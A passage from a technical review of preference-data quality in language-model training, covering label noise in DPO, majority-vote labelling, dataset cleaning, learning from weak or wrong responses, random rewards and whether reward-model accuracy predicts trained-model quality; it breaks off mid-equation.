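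Labelling errors that share a pattern can also affect what the model learns about other problems. Luo and colleagues simulated preferences that depend on several features of a response, and measured the angle between the true direction of preference and the one DPO learned. With perfect labels the angle was about 9 degrees. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, flipping labels at random raised it to 22 degrees, and flips linked to an irrelevant feature raised it to 34 degrees. At a flip rate of 40%, linked flips raised it to 58 degrees, and none of the correction methods they tried recovered the true direction. Linked flips did more harm than random ones when the features had a skewed distribution, but not when the distribution was symmetric.

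### Majority-vote labels on maths

Prasad and colleagues' self-consistency preference optimization (ScPO) shows how labels with real errors compare with labels from an answer key. It labels pairs by majority vote, selecting a response with the most common answer and rejecting one with the least common.

The margin of the vote determines how much the pair counts in training. If $V(y)$ is the number of votes for the answer in response $y$ and $k$ is the number of responses, the weight is

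$$
w = \frac{V(y_s) - V(y_r)}{k}
$$

In the problem about Natalia's clips, suppose six responses give 72, one gives 144 and one gives 96. The pair's weight is (6 − 1)/8, or 0.625. The weight multiplies both the DPO loss and the added term that raises the probability of the selected response.

In an appendix, Prasad and colleagues support using votes as a measure of confidence by comparing vote counts with correctness. They used Somers' D, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. It was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on MATH and 0.92 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. On GSM8K it fell to 0.39 with two responses per problem and rose to 0.89 with sixteen. They attribute the lower value on MATH to its difficulty, but ZebraLogic was even harder for the models they tested. Its correlation may be higher because each answer is a whole grid of values, so two responses rarely make exactly the same mistakes.

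They trained Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, for two rounds with labels from different sources. For the majority-vote version, a related model also wrote new problems without answers, and the vote filtered out those on which responses disagreed too much. The starting model solved 41.2% of the GSM8K test problems. The table shows the results after training:

| Source of labels | Problems, round 1 | Solved after round 1 | Problems, round 2 | Solved after round 2 |
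| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 5,500 | 48.7% | 4,400 | 50.1% |
| Majority vote | 5,300 | 61.0% | 6,500 | 63.9% |
| Answer key | 4,400 | 61.4% | 5,700 | 64.3% |
| Answer key, plus votes on new problems | 6,300 | 63.6% | 10,200 | 66.6% |

Training on the majority vote's labels worked almost as well as training on the answer key's. The final scores differed by 0.4 points, or about five of the 1,319 test problems, and each score has a margin of error of about ±2.6 points. The reward model's labels gave a score 13.8 points below the vote's. Label accuracy could explain these results only if the vote's errors on the problems it kept barely lowered the score while the reward model's errors lowered it a lot.

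### What else differed between the models

Weighting explains only a little of the gap between the majority-vote pairs and the reward-model pairs. When Prasad and colleagues weighted the majority-vote pairs equally, as they had the reward-model pairs, the final score fell from 63.9% to 62.6%.

The choice of problems is harder to separate from the labels. The labellers differed in which problems they dropped and which responses they picked. In the second round, 5,100 of the 6,500 majority-vote problems were new, while the reward model was given no new ones. From that round on, the available responses also differed, because each newly trained model generated its own.

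In a repeat with Llama-3.1 8B, a slightly newer model, the vote's lead over the reward model shrank from 13.8 points to 4.2. After two rounds, the model scored 60.0% with the reward model's labels, 64.2% with the vote's and 65.5% with the answer key's. In the first round, it scored higher with the vote's labels than with the answer key's, 61.6% against 60.1%. The vote's labels covered 12,400 problems and the answer key's 5,600, and the extra problems may have made up for the wrong labels.

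Part of the vote's advantage also seems to come from consistency. After the first round of training with Llama-3, the model trained on the vote's labels led the one trained on the reward model's labels by 12 points on single answers. When each model answered every test problem eight times and its most common answer was scored, the lead was only 1.5 points (71.5% to 70.0%). The model trained on the reward model's labels therefore often produced the right answer, but less reliably. After a second round of training, however, its score on the most common answer fell to 61.3%, while the other model's barely changed, at 71.1%.

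The rejected responses mattered too. Prasad and colleagues also used majority votes to choose responses for the model to imitate, without pairing them with rejected ones. After two rounds on nearly the same number of problems, this gave 56.7%, 7 points below the result with preference pairs.

Prasad and colleagues' MATH experiment comes closer to isolating label accuracy, because they raised the share of votes that the most common answer needed while keeping the labeller and training method the same. The starting model solved 14.5% of the test problems.

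| Minimum share of votes | Pairs | Half-credit accuracy | Correctly ordered minus reversed pairs | Test problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6,700 | 59% | about 1,200 | 15.4% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 72% | about 1,060 | 16.3% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 78.5% | about 1,030 | 17.4% |
| 70% | 700 | 84% | about 480 | 14.8% |

The fourth column is the number of pairs multiplied by the gap between the shares of selected and rejected responses that are right. This equals the surplus of correctly ordered pairs over reversed ones. Raising the threshold from 10% to 50% removed nearly three quarters of the pairs but hardly changed the surplus, because many of the removed pairs were ties and the rest were reversed almost as often as they were correctly ordered. The trained model improved by 1.9 points. Raising the threshold to 70% made the labels even more accurate, but it halved the surplus, and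 almost all the benefit of training disappeared.

This is good evidence that accurate labels help when the amount of useful signal stays about the same. But a higher threshold also selects easier problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label accuracy. The table gives only one score per setting, and differences of about a point between neighbouring rows could be chance.

### Cleaning preference data

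Outside maths, developers often try to improve a dataset by removing suspicious pairs or flipping their labels. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 such methods on four preference datasets. They trained Llama-3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and used a separate reward model to score the resulting models' responses.

The most consistent method removed a pair if most of a committee of six reward models scored the rejected response higher than the selected one. The table compares this with flipping the labels of those pairs instead, and with a filter that ignores labels and keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most topic and task tags. Higher scores are better, but the numbers have no fixed scale.

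| Dataset | Original data | Committee, removed | Committee, flipped | Most tags kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.72 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 7.03 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 6.52 |

Removing the flagged pairs gave the best score on every dataset, while flipping their labels gave worse models than the original data on three of the four. If the committee had mostly found simple labelling mistakes, flipping should have helped too. Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs and found many vague prompts, such as greetings or requests missing necessary information. Some of the flagged labels were correct. Removing a pair with a poor prompt can help even when its label is right, but flipping that label adds an error.

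The filter based on tags also beat the original data on three datasets, although one of those gains was tiny. Better results after cleaning therefore don't establish that the labels are more accurate. Yeh and Li had no true labels to compare with, so they couldn't count how many errors each method removed. They also measured success with a reward model, which may share some of the committee's preferences. The committee method still carried over fairly well to other models, raising the score in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

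### Different results from equally accurate labels

*Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of building preference data for three Qwen2.5 models. Both used known answers to select correct responses and reject wrong ones, and both used DPO with the added term for selected responses. The standard method paired the responses as generated, while the new method, HSIR, added more correct responses to difficult problems and dropped repetitive ones. If label accuracy determined the quality of the trained model, the two methods should give similar results.

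HSIR found the extra responses by searching wrong solutions for a point where the model had reached the right answer before switching to a wrong one. It cut the solution off there and prompted the model to answer. It detected repetition by measuring how similar the model's internal activity was across a solution.

After three rounds, the models trained with the standard method solved an average of 68.0% of the problems in GSM8K and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. HSIR raised the average to 73.4%, even though it used slightly fewer pairs. The difference was much larger on MedQA than on GSM8K. For the largest model, three rounds of the standard method lowered the MedQA score from 62.5% to 60.6%, while HSIR raised it to 70.5%.

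So perfect agreement with known answers didn't prevent a decline. On multiple-choice questions, a model can reach the right option through bad reasoning, so some selected responses may have been poor examples. The 5-point gap is larger than the difference between majority-vote and answer-key labels in either of Prasad and colleagues' GSM8K experiments.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test of label accuracy would change only the labels, use several seeds, and use problems with known answers. Luo and colleagues did the first two, but used general prompts without an answer key. Prasad and colleagues had answer keys, but when they compared labellers, they changed the problems and responses as well as the labels.

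One could start with a fixed set of maths or code pairs, each with one right response and one wrong one, so that every pair has a known correct label. The same model would then train on several versions of the dataset:

- labels from the answer key
- labels from the labeller under test, such as a reward model or a majority vote
- labels from the answer key with random flips at the labeller's error rate

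Comparing the labeller's version with the answer key's would show how much the labeller's errors worsen the trained model. Comparing the labeller's version with the randomly flipped one would show whether the pattern of errors matters as well as their number. If the labeller is wrong on 21% of pairs, for example, these last two versions both have a decided-pair accuracy of 79%, so any difference between the trained models would have to come from which pairs are wrong.

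Every version needs the same pair weights, loss and number of training steps. The test should also stop after one round, because in later rounds the models would write different responses, and the comparison would again mix the effect of the labels with the effect of new data.

Finally, one needs to train repeatedly on the answer-key labels with different seeds to estimate how much results vary when the labels don't change. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the win rates of the three DPO models trained on the original labels had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. With that much variation and three runs per version, two averages would have to differ by about 2.5 points to be distinguishable from chance. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 11 runs per version.

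The repeated runs should also go through the same selection process as the other runs. Prasad and colleagues trained for ten passes and kept the version of the model that did best on about 800 development problems with known answers. Picking the best of several noisy scores can produce an apparent gain by itself, so the estimate of chance variation has to include this effect.

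## Why do pairs that fail the check still improve models?

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained a model to prefer wrong answers to maths problems over right ones, and its maths scores went up. They wanted to know how much of the benefit of preference training comes from the correctness of the final answer. Using responses to 3,500 problems generated by Nvidia's open reasoning model Nemotron-4B, they built four sets of pairs, one for each combination of right and wrong answers in the selected and rejected responses. They then trained a larger model, Nemotron-8B, on each set with DPO.

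The starting model averaged about 71.1% on seven maths tests and 56.65% on two science tests. The table shows its averages after training, along with the half-credit accuracy of each set (ties count as half a success):

| Selected response | Rejected response | Half-credit accuracy | Maths | Science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | wrong | 100% | 73.0% | 57.26% |
| right | right | 50% | 71.9–73.0% | 56.72% |
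| wrong | wrong | 50% | 71.9% | 57.09% |
| wrong | right | 0% | 71.9–73.0% | 56.63% |

Pairs with a right selected response and a wrong rejected one gave the best maths score, as expected from their reward accuracy. Pairs with two wrong responses gave the worst, below even the fully reversed pairs, where the selected response is wrong and the rejected one is right. In science, the two sets with wrong rejected responses gave the highest scores, and the reversed pairs did not change the score. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning may carry over to other subjects better than learning to imitate right solutions, but the science scores differ by only 0.63 points, so they support this idea only weakly.

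The maths differences are also small. The average gives equal weight to all seven tests, and two of them, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, have only 30 problems each. Reliably solving one more AIME problem adds about half a point to the average, and Lee and colleagues report no repeated training runs. The order of the four sets could therefore be due to chance. More surprisingly, reversing every label lowered the score by at most 1.1 points and still left the model above its starting score.

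### Better reasoning or better answers?

In their other experiments, Lee and colleagues always took the rejected responses from s1-3B, a small reasoning model, and the selected ones from one of six stronger models. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the responses from 1 to 5 on five qualities: step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before), faithful use of the facts in the problem, a sensible overall strategy, accurate computation and a lack of padding.

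As the selected responses came from stronger models, the average gap in step coherence between selected and rejected responses grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points. The trained model's science and coding scores rose as the gap widened, but its maths scores hardly changed. Lee and colleagues think the starting model was already too good at maths to gain much more. Even the pairs with the smallest gap, which preferred s1-7B responses to s1-3B responses without checking any answers, improved maths about as much as right-over-wrong pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. Training the model to imitate the s1-7B responses made it worse.

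Another experiment used only the pairs with the largest gap in one quality, chosen from 16,500 pairs in which the selected response came from s1-32B and the rejected one from s1-3B. Training on 1,000 of these pairs raised scores by up to 2 points on the easier maths tests and 2.3 on the harder ones. With 5,000, the model did about as well as with the full set. Step coherence was the most consistently effective quality to select by.

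This doesn't separate coherence from correctness. The two models average 72.5% and 34.7% on the seven maths tests, so in many of the pairs with a large coherence gap, the selected response is probably also right and the rejected one wrong. Step coherence is also hard to distinguish from strategy, because 87% of the top 1,000 pairs by one measure were also in the top 1,000 by the other. There was no comparison with a random subset of the same size, so it is unclear how much the selection helped, and 5,000 random pairs might have been enough.

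### Learning from two weak models

These experiments build on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, in which Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a preference pair can improve a model even if both responses are worse than what the model could already write. The selected response only has to be better than the rejected one. Training a model to imitate a weak response makes its own responses worse, but a comparison between two weak responses can still indicate the direction in which to improve.

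They first demonstrated this with something easy to count, the number of bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, used 5.9 on average before training:

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

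After learning to prefer three headings to two, the model went far beyond both examples and turned almost every word into a heading. Extrapolating in the direction of the preference is useful if the preferred responses are more often correct, but DPO can also greatly exaggerate a trivial difference, as it did here.

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on a full training recipe. The preference data for Tülu 3, an open model, came from about 271,000 prompts. Large models wrote most of the responses and GPT-4o graded them, and the grading alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but used a much simpler rule, always selecting the response from Qwen 2.5 3B and rejecting the one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Training on these pairs raised the model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data.

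Qwen 2.5 3B, however, scores 63.1% on MATH, about twice the starting model's 31.2%, so the trained model's rise to 42.6% on that test doesn't show that a model can improve by learning from weaker responses. The GSM8K results are clearer evidence of this. When the selected responses came from Llama 3.2 3B and the rejected ones from Llama 3.2 1B, the trained model's score rose from 76.0% to 81.5%, although Llama 3.2 3B itself scores only 75.7%.

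GPT-4o's preferences agreed with the labels based on model size on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, but Geng and colleagues don't report how often those labels agree with known answers. The two models' GSM8K scores, 77.7% and 66.2%, allow an estimate for that benchmark. If the pairs came from the GSM8K test problems, half-credit accuracy would be ½(1 + 0.777 − 0.662), or about 56%, and strict pair accuracy would be between 11.5% and 33.8%. The dataset looks poor by either measure, yet training on the Qwen pairs raised the GSM8K score by 7.4 points.

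Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o's preferences changed about one label in five but didn't help. The average was 62.9, slightly lower than with the size-based labels.

The size of the quality gap mattered more. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o grade the responses from 1 to 5. The trained models improved as the average gap between selected and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. But two of the datasets made the model worse, even though their selected responses were better than their rejected ones. In both datasets, the selected responses came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. During training, the probability of both the selected and the rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this fall does the most harm when both responses are much better than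 what the model would write itself, because the model then learns to avoid good responses.

### Why being right more often can be enough

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method that classifies inputs by adding up weighted features. A classifier's weights and the correct rule can each be pictured as an arrow, and the classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between the two.

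Two imperfect teachers label each input, and a student learns to prefer the label from the more accurate teacher. If $\theta_s$ and $\theta_r$ are the weights of the teachers who supply the selected and rejected labels, the student moves on average in the direction

$$
\frac{\theta_s}{\lVert\theta_s\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}
$$

Suppose the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. Their arrows are 54° and 72° from the correct one, so if each has length 1, they extend 0.59 and 0.31 in the correct direction. Subtracting the weaker teacher's arrow from the stronger's leaves 0.28 in that direction. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' mistakes, which could cancel the benefit if they reinforced the student's own. But with many features, unrelated mistakes are nearly always close to perpendicular, so they do little harm at first, though they build up if training goes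 on too long. With more than 2,000 features, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve a student that is 80% accurate.

Ties have no effect here, because the selected and rejected labels cancel when the teachers agree. The teacher that supplies the selected labels only has to be right more often than the one that supplies the rejected labels, which is the same as half-credit accuracy above 50%. This helps explain how a dataset with very low strict pair accuracy can be useful.

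The proof assumes that the teachers' mistakes are unrelated to the student's. Language models learn from similar text and often make the same mistakes, so the guarantee may not hold for them. The proof also can't explain the gain from reversed pairs, because when every selected answer is wrong and every rejected one is right, the average step points away from the correct rule.

### Why did reversed pairs help in one study and hurt in another?

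Geng and colleagues paired responses that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote to 50,000 prompts with responses from a 3B model in the same family. Training the 8B model to prefer its own responses raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, while reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. They concluded that the gain came from which response in each pair was preferred, and not from preference training in general. This conclusion seems to contradict the later maths experiment.

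The two studies are easier to compare if one separates the effect of the order from the change that both orders have in common:

| | Start | Better response selected | Worse response selected | Effect of order | Shared change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geng and colleagues, eight benchmarks | 63.9 | 64.3 | 63.2 | ±0.55 | −0.15 |
| Lee and colleagues, seven maths tests | 71.1 | 73.0 | 71.9–73.0 | ±0.55 at most | +1.35 to +1.9 |

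The shared change is the average of the two trained scores, one for each label order, minus the starting score. The effect of order is half the difference between the two trained scores. Label order made little difference in either study, but the shared change was close to zero in one and well over a point in the other. An explanation therefore has to account for a gain that doesn't depend on which response was selected.

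It is hard to explain why DPO would improve a model with both the original and the swapped labels. Before training, the loss gives every pair the same weight, so swapping the labels exactly reverses the first update. If a small step in one direction improves the model, an equally small step in the opposite direction should make it worse. For both orders to help, the gain has to come from later in training, when the two runs' updates are no longer exact opposites, or from how the researchers measured it.

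Part of the shared gain may come from measurement. Lee and colleagues saved several versions of the model during training and kept the best-performing one, without saying which problems they used to choose it. Suppose five versions were all equal in ability to the starting model, and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the five would score about 0.6 points above the starting model on average. This effect could produce the entire shared gain only if the standard deviation were at least 1.2 points.

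Errors in the answer check can't explain the gain. In Xu and colleagues' audit, 38.5% of the responses marked wrong were actually right. If the same were true here, 38.5% of the reversed pairs would be ties between two right answers, but the other 61.5% would still favour a wrong answer over a right one.

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from the quality of the reasoning, apart from the answer. That could explain why pairs with two right or two wrong responses help, if the selected responses were better reasoned, but the paper doesn't describe ordering those pairs by quality. It doesn't explain why reversed pairs, which select a wrong response over a right one, also help. For that, the wrong responses would have to be better reasoned on average than the right ones. Selecting the right ones should then have done harm, but it gave the best result.

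Reasoning quality better explains what Geng and colleagues found. Their two Llama models solve 83.7% and 75.7% of GSM8K problems, so half-credit accuracy on such problems would be only 54% in the original order and 46% in reverse. Yet reversing the order changed the average by 1.1 points, as much as going from 100% to 0% accuracy could have done in the maths experiment. This comparison is rough because the prompts and tests were different. Responses from a larger model probably differ from a smaller model's in more than the final answer, whereas Lee and colleagues took both responses from the same model.

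The remaining possibility is that almost any preference training would have helped Nemotron-8B. The headings experiment is evidence against this as a general rule, since training on pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing. Testing it for Nemotron-8B would require training on the same pairs in random order, with several seeds and a stopping point chosen in advance.

### Gains from random rewards

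Meaningless labels have also improved models in reinforcement learning, though the gains depend heavily on the model. In 2025, Shao and colleagues rewarded a model's responses at random. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points this way, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on MATH-500 and found the same split. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers that had won a majority vote both clearly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The same rewards had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. Even a closely related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gained only slightly.

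One reason may be that the starting score was too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat template, the standard layout for prompts, sharply lowers the scores of the Qwen base models. A model that only adapts to the layout can then appear to have learned maths.

Another possible reason is that the model had seen the test problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve answers it had memorised but didn't normally use. If so, the gain would be weak evidence of how the model would do on new problems.

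The training method may also contribute. Many reinforcement learning methods clip their updates to limit how much a single step can change the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that under random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how widely the model spreads probability across responses. A model that already favours right answers could score higher just by becoming more consistent.

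Another possible explanation is that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong responses for random rewards to reinforce. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Its experiment used two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of main pre-training and one from slightly later, after 5 billion more tokens (words or parts of words). Both versions trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, including the same number of wrong responses rewarded by accident. The outcomes still differed, so something about the model itself must have mattered.

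These experiments don't explain the result for Nemotron-8B, because none of them used DPO, which doesn't clip its updates in this way. They do show that a higher score after training doesn't prove that the labels were informative. Ideally, the comparison with random labels would also cover a second model family.

### Training only on wrong answers

Before either of the studies of quality gaps, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn from wrong answers alone in *Varying Shades of Wrong*. Some wrong answers are closer to correct than others. If the shortest path through a network has length 5, a path of length 8 is a better attempt than one of length 11. The researchers collected wrong answers to four kinds of task, had GPT-4o judge which were less wrong, and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs per experiment.

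Every such pair is a tie under the answer check, however it is labeled. The training pairs all came from Llama 3 8B's own responses. The "known order" labels came from a formula that uses the right answer to measure how wrong each response is. The table shows the percentage of right answers on three of the tasks.

| Task | Before training | Wrong over wrong, GPT-4o's order | Wrong over wrong, known order | Right over wrong |
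| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filling gaps in a set of linked facts | 55.5 | 58.4 | 57.6 | 80.5 |
| Common-sense questions | 66.9 | 68.1 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Shortest paths | 14.2 | 29.2 | 18.2 | 15.3 |

Pairs of wrong answers helped on all three tasks, but on the first they helped much less than pairs with a right answer. On the shortest-path task, in contrast, wrong answers ordered by GPT-4o doubled the score, while wrong answers in their known order and right-over-wrong pairs added only a few points. Across all their experiments, Yao and colleagues found no significant link between the accuracy of the order and the gain in right answers, although a more accurate order went with larger gains on one task, writing short biographies.

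The lack of a link is weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter. The test sets had only about 62 questions for each of the first two tasks and 38 for shortest paths. Yao and colleagues used a single random seed and searched 81 combinations of training settings using equally small validation sets. With that much noise, the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

The method also failed on some datasets. On MedMCQA, which contains medical questions, every version scored slightly below the starting model's 56.6%. On SciBench, which contains university-level science problems, the starting model scored 10.5% and the results ranged from 6.8% to 10.8%. Yao and colleagues had no good way to measure how wrong an answer was on these two datasets, and they suggest that the judge needs to make finer distinctions between wrong answers.

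On the network problems, replacing DPO with each of four similar methods, without retuning the settings, gave worse results. The model collapsed in all six experiments with SimPO and in four of the six with IPO, while ORPO and SPPO gave worse results than no training. Gains from wrong-over-wrong pairs therefore depend on the training method as well as on the data.

### How good is the selected response?

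An answer check treats all correct responses alike, whether they are clear explanations or barely readable. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether such differences matter for DPO training. They started from the same model as the Tülu 3 experiments and used five responses per prompt, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. They then varied either the selected or the rejected response while keeping the other fixed. The table shows their results on UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's responses to a reference model's, corrected for length.

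| Selected | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (starting model) | | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| low | worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |
| medium | worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| high | worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| best | worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| best | low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| best | medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| best | high | 33.6 | 79.0 |

Improving the selected response raised the AlpacaEval score by almost 11 points, while changing the rejected response moved it by only 3. In a separate test with identical selected responses, widening the quality gap added 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in another. For conversation, the quality of the selected response seems to matter most. GSM8K scores changed much less. An improvement in a reward model's ranking doesn't necessarily mean more answers are right.

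Pan and colleagues go further and say that the selected responses effectively set a ceiling on the trained model. This conflicts with the gains from weak pairs, but their own mathematics allows a model to exceed the ceiling. If the selected and rejected responses come independently from the distributions $\pi_s$ and $\pi_r$, they show that the model with the lowest DPO loss is

$$
\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_s(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)
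$$

Suppose the starting model answers a problem correctly 80% of the time, while 60% of the selected responses and 40% of the rejected ones are right. For simplicity, let $\beta = 1$ and assume that $\pi_s/\pi_r$ is the same for all right responses and the same for all wrong ones. The ratio is then 1.5 for right responses and 0.67 for wrong ones, so training multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.25, from 4:1 to 9:1. The trained model is right 90% of the time, well above the 60% in its selected responses. If the selected and rejected labels were swapped, it would be right 64% of the time.

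The ceiling does hold in one special case, when $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the starting model. Then $\pi_r$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and the trained model matches the selected responses exactly. Pan and colleagues found that DPO also behaved almost like plain imitation of the selected responses when the rejected responses came from the model as it trained. Whether weak selected responses are good enough therefore depends on which rejected responses the developer pairs them with.

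The experimental results differ less than the claims made about them. Geng and colleagues also found that very weak selected responses limited the gain, but that the quality of those responses made little difference once it reached the level of the model being trained. They averaged scores on 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or code, whereas the large gains that Pan and colleagues found were in a judge's preferences between conversational responses.

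### Which response should be rejected?

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that rejecting the worst available response can backfire. They drew up to 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and paired the highest scorer with the lowest. As the number of responses grew, the trained models generally stopped improving or got worse, even though more responses should have made good pairs easier to find.

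They then picked seven responses per prompt, at different points in the range of scores, and trained each of four starting models on all 21 possible pairings. The best results usually came from selecting a response about two standard deviations above the average score and rejecting one about two standard deviations below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave an AlpacaEval 2 score of 48.2%, about 3 points more than pairing the highest with the lowest. Pairs whose scores were too close together did much worse. When the rejected response was one standard deviation above the average, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 34.6%.

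The lowest-scoring of 200 responses may be so bad that the model learns little from rejecting it. Training on these pairs gave the lowest loss of the six pairings that Xiao and colleagues tracked, but not the best model, which they take as a sign of overfitting. They advise rejecting the worst of five random responses and selecting the best of a much larger number. On a maths problem, an answer check would mark both a garbled response and a careful solution with one slip as wrong, so reward accuracy would be the same whichever the developer rejected.

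None of the 21 pairings left a model below its starting score, which Xiao and colleagues present as evidence that DPO is robust. But the selected response in each pair always scored higher than the rejected one, so this doesn't show that DPO helps regardless of how the pairs are chosen. They also measured only instruction following, using a judge model, not the share of right answers.

### Are difficult pairs worth more?

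Reward accuracy also gives an easy pair the same weight as a difficult one. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) measured difficulty with a model that had already been through DPO. It calculated the model's implicit reward for both responses in each pair and kept the 10% of pairs in which the selected response had the smallest lead. On AlpacaEval 2, models trained on this tenth of the data did about as well as, or better than, models trained on all of it. For the Skywork dataset, the score was 20.6%, compared with 18.1% for the full set and 19.6% for a random tenth.

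Qi and colleagues also used the selected pairs to train reward models, but selecting for difficulty brought no clear benefit on reasoning. On the reasoning part of a test of reward-model accuracy, the model trained on the difficult Skywork pairs scored 61.4%, compared with 83.5% for the one trained on the full dataset. Most of that drop came from having less data, since a model trained on a random tenth of the dataset scored 63.4%. However, the difficult pairs did worse than a random tenth on three of the four datasets they tried.

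The way they measured difficulty may be part of the reason. They kept pairs with the lowest leads first, including negative ones, so they started with the pairs where the model most strongly preferred the rejected response. Some of these are hard problems that the model gets wrong, but others are probably labelling errors. Luo and colleagues' method, described earlier, gives less weight to pairs with this kind of disagreement. For maths and code, an answer check could help distinguish the two by showing which difficult pairs have a wrong answer selected over a right one.

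## Do more accurate reward models train better models?

Researchers have also tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the language model trained with it. Reward-model accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher. The results are relevant to preference data because a reward model can label pairs, and because its accuracy is the same kind of count as reward accuracy.

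In most of these studies, though, the reward model scores new responses throughout training instead of labeling a fixed dataset. The language model writes responses, and training, commonly with proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes those with above-average scores more likely. The cycle then repeats with the changed model, so a fault in the reward model can affect more and more responses, unlike a wrong label in a fixed dataset.

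Several studies also use best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

### Ten reward models with different error rates

People can't score every new response during training, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a reward model as the true standard instead. They trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs, after randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated one model as the standard and the other nine as imperfect substitutes for it. Each model took a turn as the standard, which gave 90 combinations of standard and substitute.

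For each combination, they measured the substitute's accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of preference pairs. They then optimised Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the substitute and divided the improvement, as scored by the standard, by the improvement from using the standard itself. If the standard raised the average score by 2 points and the substitute raised it by 1.5, the result was 0.75.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The relationship is strong enough to help a developer rule out bad reward models, though Wen and colleagues call it weak. Accuracy is less useful for finding the best reward model. With PPO, the most accurate substitute had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52, about what it would get by always ranking second.

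These correlations are imprecise. An appendix gives 0.48 instead of 0.61 for what appears to be the same PPO setting. The ten reward models differed only in their random label errors, while a developer usually has to choose between reward models with different training data. In a further best-of-n test, accuracy was much less predictive for reward models trained on different data than for those built from different base models.

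How well accuracy predicted the result also depended on the test pairs. Wen and colleagues ranked several responses to each prompt by the standard's scores and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, the most predictive pairs had a selected response from the middle of the ranking and a rejected one from lower down. For PPO, the most predictive pairs had a selected response from near the top and a rejected one from the middle. PPO changes the model more, so most of its later responses would have ranked high at the start, and so the reward model has to tell good responses from each other.

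Using test responses from the model being optimised did not reliably help. Compared with using the original RewardBench responses, the correlation between accuracy and results was slightly higher for PPO, at 0.65, but much lower for best-of-n, at 0.64. On maths prompts, the correlation was 0.61 for best-of-n and 0.15 for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompts affect one another during PPO training.

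### Choosing responses by a noisy score

A reward model's score is $r = q + z$, where $q$ is the response's true quality and $z$ is the error. The highest-scoring responses tend to have high quality and a large positive error, so when responses are chosen by score, their scores overstate the improvement in quality. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

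Wen and colleagues worked out the size of the effect for independent, normally distributed quality and errors, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$. The real share of an apparent improvement is then

$$
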